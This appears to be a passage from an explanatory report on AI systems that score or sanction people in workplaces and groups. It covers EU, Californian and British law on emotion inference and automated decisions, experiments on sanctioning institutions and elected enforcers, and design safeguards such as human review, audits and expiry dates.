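The ruling lets employers monitor workers more closely than the CNIL wanted, but requires them to justify how long they keep the results. It doesn't make every scanner system legal, because the court relied on details such as the ten-minute threshold. A court could reject a system that flagged every 30-second pause.

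### People who work through apps

The Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to people who get their work through an app, such as delivery riders. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, even if the data comes from text. It also may not process their private conversations or collect data about them when they are neither working nor offering to work.

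Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The tutoring platform that suspends people automatically would therefore probably have to change its system, not just document it better. Workers can also ask for an explanation of important decisions and request a review, and the platform must respond to that request within two weeks.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has done this, so a rider's rights may depend on whether their government met the deadline.

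### California and Britain

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee will have to notify them in writing afterwards. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system mainly used.

Employers also may not rely on such a system alone for these decisions. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that if employers rely mainly on the system, a human has to corroborate the result. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the rules cover employers of any size and many statistical tools not marketed as AI. The rules also prohibit using these tools to predict which workers will exercise their employment rights and then acting against those workers.

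A lot depends on what "mainly" means. An employer could say that a score was only one of several factors, so no notice was required, and an employee who never received a notice would find this hard to dispute. The penalty is also small, at $500 per violation. If each missing notice counts as one violation, an employer that wrongly left out 100 would face $50,000. By comparison, GDPR fines for serious breaches can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

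The legislature passed another bill on workplace AI, AB 1883, in the same session. The governor can veto bills the legislature passes, and did so with SB 947's predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025.

Britain relies on general principles, which existing regulators apply in their own sectors. Its data protection law still covers workplace scores, but in 2025 Parliament loosened the British version of Article 22. Employers may let software make most significant decisions alone if they inform the person and let them contest the result and bring in a human. Relying on general principles avoids awkward distinctions such as the one between voices and text. But no specific ban covers tone scores, so a worker who objects to one has to show that the employer broke a more general rule.

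### One score under these rules

Suppose a company in the EU uses an AI system to give each of its customer support teams a monthly score based on members' tone of voice on calls, the wording of their messages to each other, and how quickly they reply. The score determines how much of a €200 monthly bonus each member receives.

| What the company does | Legal position in the EU |
|---|---|
| Infers from members' voices whether they are friendly or irritated | Banned |
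| Infers their mood from their typing rhythm | Banned |
| Infers their mood from the wording of messages | Not banned, on the Commission's interpretation, but high-risk |
| Scores how quickly they reply | High-risk |
| Uses the score to set the bonus | High-risk, and possibly an automated decision under Article 22 |
| Gives the score to landlords, who reject low scorers | Probably banned as social scoring |
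| Gives members private feedback on voluntary training | Neither banned nor high-risk |

The European Commission lists as banned a system that monitors the emotional tone of teams on video calls, even if it is meant to prevent conflict. Averaging the voices across a team therefore wouldn't make a tone score legal. The ban on social scoring also covers groups.

The company could instead transcribe the calls and have the AI system judge only the words. Under the Commission's interpretation, this would probably avoid the ban, although workers might notice little difference. The system would still be high-risk because its output affects pay.

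Until December 2027, the GDPR would be the company's main legal problem with the rest of the score. The company would have to justify reading the messages, tell members what it collects, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Article 22 would apply only if losing part of the bonus counts as a significant effect. Someone earning €2,000 a month could reasonably argue that it does, since the full €200 is 10% of their pay.

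California's SB 947 would require notice if the company used the score to discipline or dismiss someone, but a smaller bonus might not count as discipline.

### Objections from employers and workers

Employers complain that the rules are too broad and too expensive to follow. The EU partly accepted this when it postponed the high-risk duties, explaining in the amending law that delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight bodies had made compliance harder than expected. In California, the governor called SB 7 unfocused and overly broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California 2026 Employment Law Update*.

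The delay is easier to justify for some duties than for others. A developer may need a technical standard to know how to test a system's accuracy, but an employer can tell workers that the system exists, or let a manager correct a wrong score, without one.

Workers' groups mostly want stronger rules. The California Federation of Labor Unions backed SB 947, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026), but the final law gives workers less than earlier drafts did. Those drafts would have let workers obtain a copy of 12 months of their data, and one would have let them sue for damages themselves. The final law gives them only a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. In Britain, Pannini and Benassi call for stricter legal requirements for human oversight.

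The legal researcher Zahra Yusifli makes a more basic criticism, that the AI Act treats workplace AI too much like a product that has to be safe and so does too little about employers' power over workers. Yusifli recommends additional rules for specific sectors. The criticism seems right for the team score. The company could test the system carefully, keep its logs and train a manager to oversee it, and still penalize people for answering messages slowly while they help an upset customer.

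## How should such a system be designed and overseen?

An AI enforcer can be lawful and still do more harm than good, because the law leaves many choices to the system's operator. The operator usually decides what to penalize, how heavily, and whether the results were worth it. Who makes these choices matters because the group's members have to live with them.

### Joining a group with sanctions

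In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would accept sanctions they could easily avoid. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment. In populations of 12, 84 people played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between two groups that played separate public goods games. In one group, members could pay to reward or punish each other after the game. Punishment had the usual 1:3 ratio, so each unit spent on it took three units from the person punished.

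In round one, only 37% of people chose the group with sanctions. At first they earned less than the other group, averaging 38.1 tokens compared with 44.4, because members punished free-riders heavily. But cooperation in the group without sanctions soon collapsed. From round five, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the group without them, and by round 30 about 93% of people had chosen sanctions.

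Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The table shows results from the last round of the original and four of the repeats.

| | Chose sanctions | Contribution with / without sanctions | Earnings with / without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 experiment | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
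| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 (not significant) |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 (not significant) |

The researchers had decided in advance to count a repeat as successful only if most people chose sanctions and those people contributed more and earned more. Five cities met all three conditions, but Oxford and Warsaw did not. If they had looked only at contributions, the researchers would have counted seven successes.

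In the 2006 experiment, a vote held before anyone had tried sanctions would probably have rejected them, so it seems better to run a short trial before members vote. Gürerk found that people who had seen how earlier groups fared were less reluctant to join a group with punishment. They also reached full cooperation sooner and lost less to punishment, so publishing the results of a trial may help later groups avoid some of the early losses.

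### Voting for a rule

People may also be more likely to follow a rule because they chose it. This is hard to test, because groups that vote for a rule contain more people who like it and would have followed it anyway. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) separated the two effects in *Institutions and Behavior*.

In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a simple game in pairs. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who didn't earned 40 each. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 60. After ten rounds, groups of four voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. The computer then either followed the vote or ignored it and decided at random, and told the students which it had done.

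| Cooperation in the first round with the fine | Group voted for the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 72% | 50% |
| People who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| People who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Among people who wanted the fine, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when the vote had decided the matter. These people had all voted the same way, so the difference can't come from who supported the fine. The vote had no immediate effect on opponents, but they cooperated more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

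The fine was weak, which probably let the vote have a larger effect. Even with the fine, people could expect to do better by cooperating only if they were at least 94% sure that their partner would cooperate too. A vote may add less when the fine is strong enough to make cooperating worthwhile whatever others do.

### Electing the enforcer

Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested elected enforcers outside the university, with 1,543 Ugandan farmers who already belonged to 50 producer cooperatives. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), the farmers played a public goods game in which one member, the monitor, could punish the others. Contributions rose when the researchers appointed the monitor, and rose further when the farmers elected one by secret ballot, even though the monitor had the same powers in both cases.

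The farmers knew each other and did business together, so the result is more relevant to real organizations than most of the student experiments. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) appears to use the same games, combined with data on the farmers' cooperatives, so the two papers don't count as separate tests.

Members can elect the person who sets the software's rules and can switch it off. An election doesn't guarantee that this person will resemble the other members. The elected monitors in Uganda were disproportionately male, locally born, educated and rich.

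An elected enforcer also needs the right incentives. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee and didn't profit from punishing. That result is a reason not to pay a software vendor per violation or let an employer keep the pay it docks.

### Voting on each penalty

Members can also vote on individual penalties. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) compared three ways of deciding whom to punish in an experiment with 480 students in Sydney. Groups of five played 20 rounds. In each round, each member either kept 50 points or gave them up so that everyone in the group received 15 points. In half of the groups, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing on the group's record as no contribution.

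In one version, each member could pay 5 points to take 15 from another member. In another, the software randomly picked one member's decision and applied it on behalf of all the others. In the third, a penalty required votes from at least three of the four other members. Under the full penalty in all three versions, the target lost 60 points and the other four members paid 5 each.

| | Each member decides | One random member decides | Majority vote |
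|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, accurate record | 23.3 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| Contribution, faulty record | 18.8 | 21.0 | 27.6 |
| Earnings, accurate record | 53.7 | 49.6 | 65.2 |
| Earnings, faulty record | 50.9 | 45.9 | 58.0 |

If nobody contributed or punished, each member would earn 50 points. When the record was faulty, members earned well over 50 points only when the group decided by vote, and they earned less than 50 when one randomly chosen member decided.

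Voting worked mainly because few members supported penalties motivated by someone else's grudge. When the record was accurate, the group never approved a penalty against a contributor. Voting reduced the harm from a faulty record but did not eliminate it. Contributors whose record was correct lost only 0.2 points a round to punishment, compared with an average of 2.0 across all contributors, so almost all of the remaining wrongful punishment came from errors in the record.

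Members of a large group can't vote on every case an AI enforcer flags, but the AI could propose penalties to a small panel of members. The panel would need its own evidence to catch the AI's errors.

### Where majorities fail

In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) grouped together people who had contributed little in an earlier game. These groups cooperated well under an imposed system of monitoring and high punishments, but not when they had to develop the system by voting. Few real groups consist entirely of such people, so this result supports a temporary imposed rule more than a permanent one.

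Majorities can also take advantage of everyone else. In an experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon, elected leaders generally secured full contributions, but sometimes a bare majority exploited the remaining members. An ordinary majority therefore shouldn't be able to remove the cap on penalties or the right to appeal.

People often hand over the power to punish when they have good reason to. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let group members transfer this power to each other. Cooperative members who didn't want to punish gave it to those who did, and cooperation survived where ordinary peer punishment failed to sustain it. Markussen and colleagues report that in the Hangzhou votes, more than 90% of groups chose the computer when only their own information was faulty. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, found that support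 for a central punisher depended on how well members could observe each other and on whether cooperative people escaped punishment. An operator who wants consent would do well to publish how often the system wrongly flags people.

### What to penalize, and how heavily

A narrow norm is easier to enforce fairly because people can see whether someone has broken it. Markussen and colleagues cite an example from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied shared resources. In Alanya, a Turkish fishery with about 100 fishers, each fisher had an assigned area, so anyone who strayed into another area was likely to meet the person fishing there. The fishers kept their catch sustainable without outside help. Two larger fisheries she studied had no such system and did not keep their catch sustainable, although size and other differences may also explain this.

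In a fishery, "stay in your area" is a far easier rule to check than "don't take too many fish". In a call center, the easily checked rule might be "answer calls while logged in" rather than "be a team player". The drawback of such rules is that people may neglect helpful conduct that the enforcer doesn't count.

Advice should usually come before a sanction, because a mistaken reminder does little harm and gives the member a chance to correct the record. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018) reports that groups needed little costly punishment when members could agree on appropriate behavior and move between groups. But advice alone may be too weak. In the Munich trust game, receivers who got only reminders to be fair returned less than those who received a grade.

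Ostrom also found that communities that had long managed a resource successfully tended to use graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or serious violations. A rough calculation shows why this suits an imperfect enforcer. With error rates of 10%, the deterrence formula gave a fine of 15 points. Suppose instead the first two flags in every ten rounds lead only to a warning, and each later flag to a fine of 17.4 points.

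| Over ten rounds | 15 points for every flag | Two warnings, then 17.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average fines for someone who always contributes | 15 | 1.5 |
| Average fines for someone who never contributes | 135 | 122 |
| Average gain from free-riding in two rounds | 0 | 13.5 |

With warnings, constant free-riding is no more profitable than before, and contributors lose only a tenth as much to wrongful fines. But occasional free-riding is deterred less, because a selfish member can use up the warnings. Warnings also protect people less if the system keeps making the same mistake about them. For example, a polite employee whose accent leads to false flags on 46% of shifts would still lose about 46 points.

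A cap limits how much one person can lose to mistaken fines. But a resident who has reached the housing cooperative's £30 limit can skip chores for the rest of the month without further fines. A cap also shouldn't make fines too small to deter free-riding. In Ambrus and Greiner's earlier experiment with faulty records, punishment that was too weak to deter it left groups poorer than no punishment at all. If members can't accept a fine large enough to deter free-riding, they should improve the evidence or do without fines.

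### What happens to the record

Old records should expire because a short penalty can be enough, as it was in the common-pool experiment. But a persistent free-rider who waits long enough will then look like a newcomer. An operator can reduce this problem by deleting the raw data early and keeping only a count of confirmed violations for somewhat longer.

A ban on using the score elsewhere stops one error from leading to several penalties. The ban might hurt a group that has no useful sanction of its own, but the group could ask its members to approve one specific additional use of the score.

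Members need to know what the enforcer counts and the penalty for each violation. In Munich, grades made people more trusting only when they understood how the grades worked. Disclosure also makes the system easier to game, because a cashier who knows that Patty counts the word "please" can say it in every sentence. To limit this, the operator can publish the norm and the penalties but choose at random which conduct to check closely.

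Finally, members should be able to leave without a penalty or a lasting bad record. Some free-riders will use this to move from group to group. But people in the 2006 experiment could leave the group that used sanctions before every round, and it still grew, so a system that benefits its members is unlikely to lose many of them by letting them leave. For someone who can't afford to quit a job, a right to opt out of the scoring system and have a person assess their work may be more useful than a right to resign.

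### What an appeal is worth

In the earlier example, an enforcer with error rates of 10% flagged 140 of 1,000 members, and 95 of those flags were wrong. Suppose someone reviews every flag and reverses 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The review removes 76 wrong flags and, on average, 4.5 correct ones. That leaves 59.5 flags, 19 of them wrong, so the share of flags that are wrong falls from 68% to 32%.

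After the review, the false-positive rate is 2% (19 of 950 contributors) and the false-negative rate is 19% (9.5 of 50 free-riders). The fine needed is then

F = 12 / (1 − 0.02 − 0.19) = 15.2

This is barely more than the original 15, while contributors' average loss to wrongful fines drops from 1.5 points a round to 0.3. The result depends on the reviewer being able to tell correct flags from mistaken ones.

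| Reviewer | Wrong flags reversed | Correct flags reversed | Share of remaining flags that are wrong | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68% | 15 |
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 32% | 15.2 |
| Defers to the machine | 10% | 5% | 67% | 15.7 |
| Forgives nearly everyone | 80% | 80% | 68% | 75 |

Human review changes almost nothing if the reviewer defers to the system. A reviewer who forgives nearly everyone spares many contributors, but each flag is still as likely to be wrong as before, and free-riding becomes very hard to deter.

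The calculation also assumes that someone reviews every flag. If only half of the flagged members appeal, whether or not they are guilty, 57% of the remaining flags will be wrong. Because people may protest less against a machine, reviewing each case before any serious penalty is safer than waiting for complaints.

### When human review is real

People who check a machine's output often accept it too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Reviewers are most likely to do this when the machine's verdict is the only evidence, when they have too many cases, or when disagreeing takes extra work or annoys a superior.

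Some workplaces already seem to have this problem. According to Kearney, Domino's driver captains have little room to refuse a write-up. In the call centers that Pannini and Benassi studied, many managers wouldn't know what to look for in a review, and at some centers workers can hardly get one.

But people don't always defer. In the Minecraft experiment, the managers advised by an AI were far more generous than it was. They had watched the players themselves and could set their own ratings. This suggests that people use their own judgment when they have their own evidence and real authority, though it is only indirect evidence about reviewers, since the managers weren't checking penalties.

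A reviewer should listen to the call or look at the work before seeing the system's decision. Reviewers also need enough time and the power to cancel the penalty, and they should not be judged by how often they agree with the system.

A very low reversal rate can be a warning sign. The careful reviewer in the example reverses 80.5 of 140 flags, or about 58%. If an operator reports that reviewers reverse only 2%, either the machine is far more accurate than in the example or the reviewers aren't checking carefully. The operator can find out which by mixing in 50 flags that are known to be wrong. The careful reviewer would catch about 40 of them, and the reviewer who defers to the machine would catch about five.

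### Checking whoever runs the system

An operator has little reason to look for errors that save money or make the system look bad, so an independent auditor should measure the error rates for each group of members. The auditor needs a random sample of all conduct, because a sample of only flagged conduct can't show how many free-riders the system misses or how often it flags people who contribute.

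A small audit can find a large bias. If an auditor listens to 20 polite shifts by employees with the misheard accent and 20 by other employees, they will find that the system flagged about nine of the first set and one of the second. But to reliably detect a difference between false-positive rates of 10% and 15%, the auditor would need almost 700 shifts from each group. So a vendor that reports finding no bias should also have to report how many cases it checked.

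Audits and appeals both depend on logs. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) warns of "unauditable authority", in which opaque systems, large numbers of decisions and limited access overwhelm the people overseeing them. It recommends keeping records of decisions. A useful record of a penalty would include the evidence, the version of the rule, the reviewer's reasons and the result of any appeal. Logs can become another form of surveillance, so the operator should keep detailed evidence only for penalties and audit samples, and delete it once the time for appeals and audits has passed.

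Representatives of the members should see the audits and be able to pause the system. They need to be involved before the organization buys it. Pannini and Benassi found that workers cared about taking part in decisions about AI as well as about accurate scores. Given who won the elections in Uganda, it would also make sense to reserve a seat for the people the system misjudges most often.

### Trials and an end date

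A trial should randomly assign whole teams to work with or without the enforcer, because teammates influence each other. The organizers should define success in advance, as Lo Iacono and colleagues did, and their measures should include members' earnings after penalties. Workplace trials should also measure stress and resignations.

Very small trials can easily mislead. Lo Iacono and colleagues increased the number of groups per city from seven to 12 because, with seven, the result could be inconclusive if a single group showed the opposite effect, while with 12 it could still be significant if as many as four groups did. A company with three teams can't learn much from its own trial, but it could pool results with other users of the same product.

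Even a successful system should end on a fixed date unless its members renew it. The operator then has to show that the system still helps, and a harmful rule does not stay in force just because nobody reviewed it.

If the system's expiry date comes too soon, the group may bear the early losses from punishment and miss the later gains. Members may also contribute less as the date approaches, although the chance of renewal should reduce this effect. A one-year term might be reasonable for a stable team. Two months before the expiry date, the operator could switch the system off for a random third of the teams. If those teams keep cooperating, the group may no longer need it.

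### Gaming, cost and delay

These safeguards have costs, and an operator could object to all of them on practical grounds.

| Objection | Reply | What remains of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riders will study the rules and appeal every flag | Check conduct at random and have reviewers use independent evidence | Some will still get away with it |
| Reviews and audits cost too much | They prevent losses to contributors, and audits can start small | A small group may be unable to afford them |
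| Penalties that come late deter less | Tell members about a flag at once and collect the fine after the review | The experiments with fines hardly tested delays |

Gaming could seriously weaken the appeals process. If free-riders learned to win 40% of their appeals instead of 10%, the fine needed would rise from 15.2 points to about 23, and the wrongful share of the remaining flags would rise from 32% to 41%. An operator should therefore keep checking how accurate the reviews are.

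In the group of 1,000, wrongful fines take 1,425 points a round without review and about 289 with it. Review therefore saves 1,136 points, or about 8 for each of the 140 reviews. If a point is worth £1 and a reviewer costs £20 an hour, a review that takes less than 24 minutes pays for itself. A reviewer could often listen to one disputed call in that time, but could not investigate a complicated complaint.

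This counts only money and assumes that the fines are lost to the group instead of being shared among its members. For a small group with little at stake, proper safeguards may cost more than free-riding. The group would then be better off with a posted rota, even if members sometimes argue about it, than with a cheap enforcer that nobody checks.
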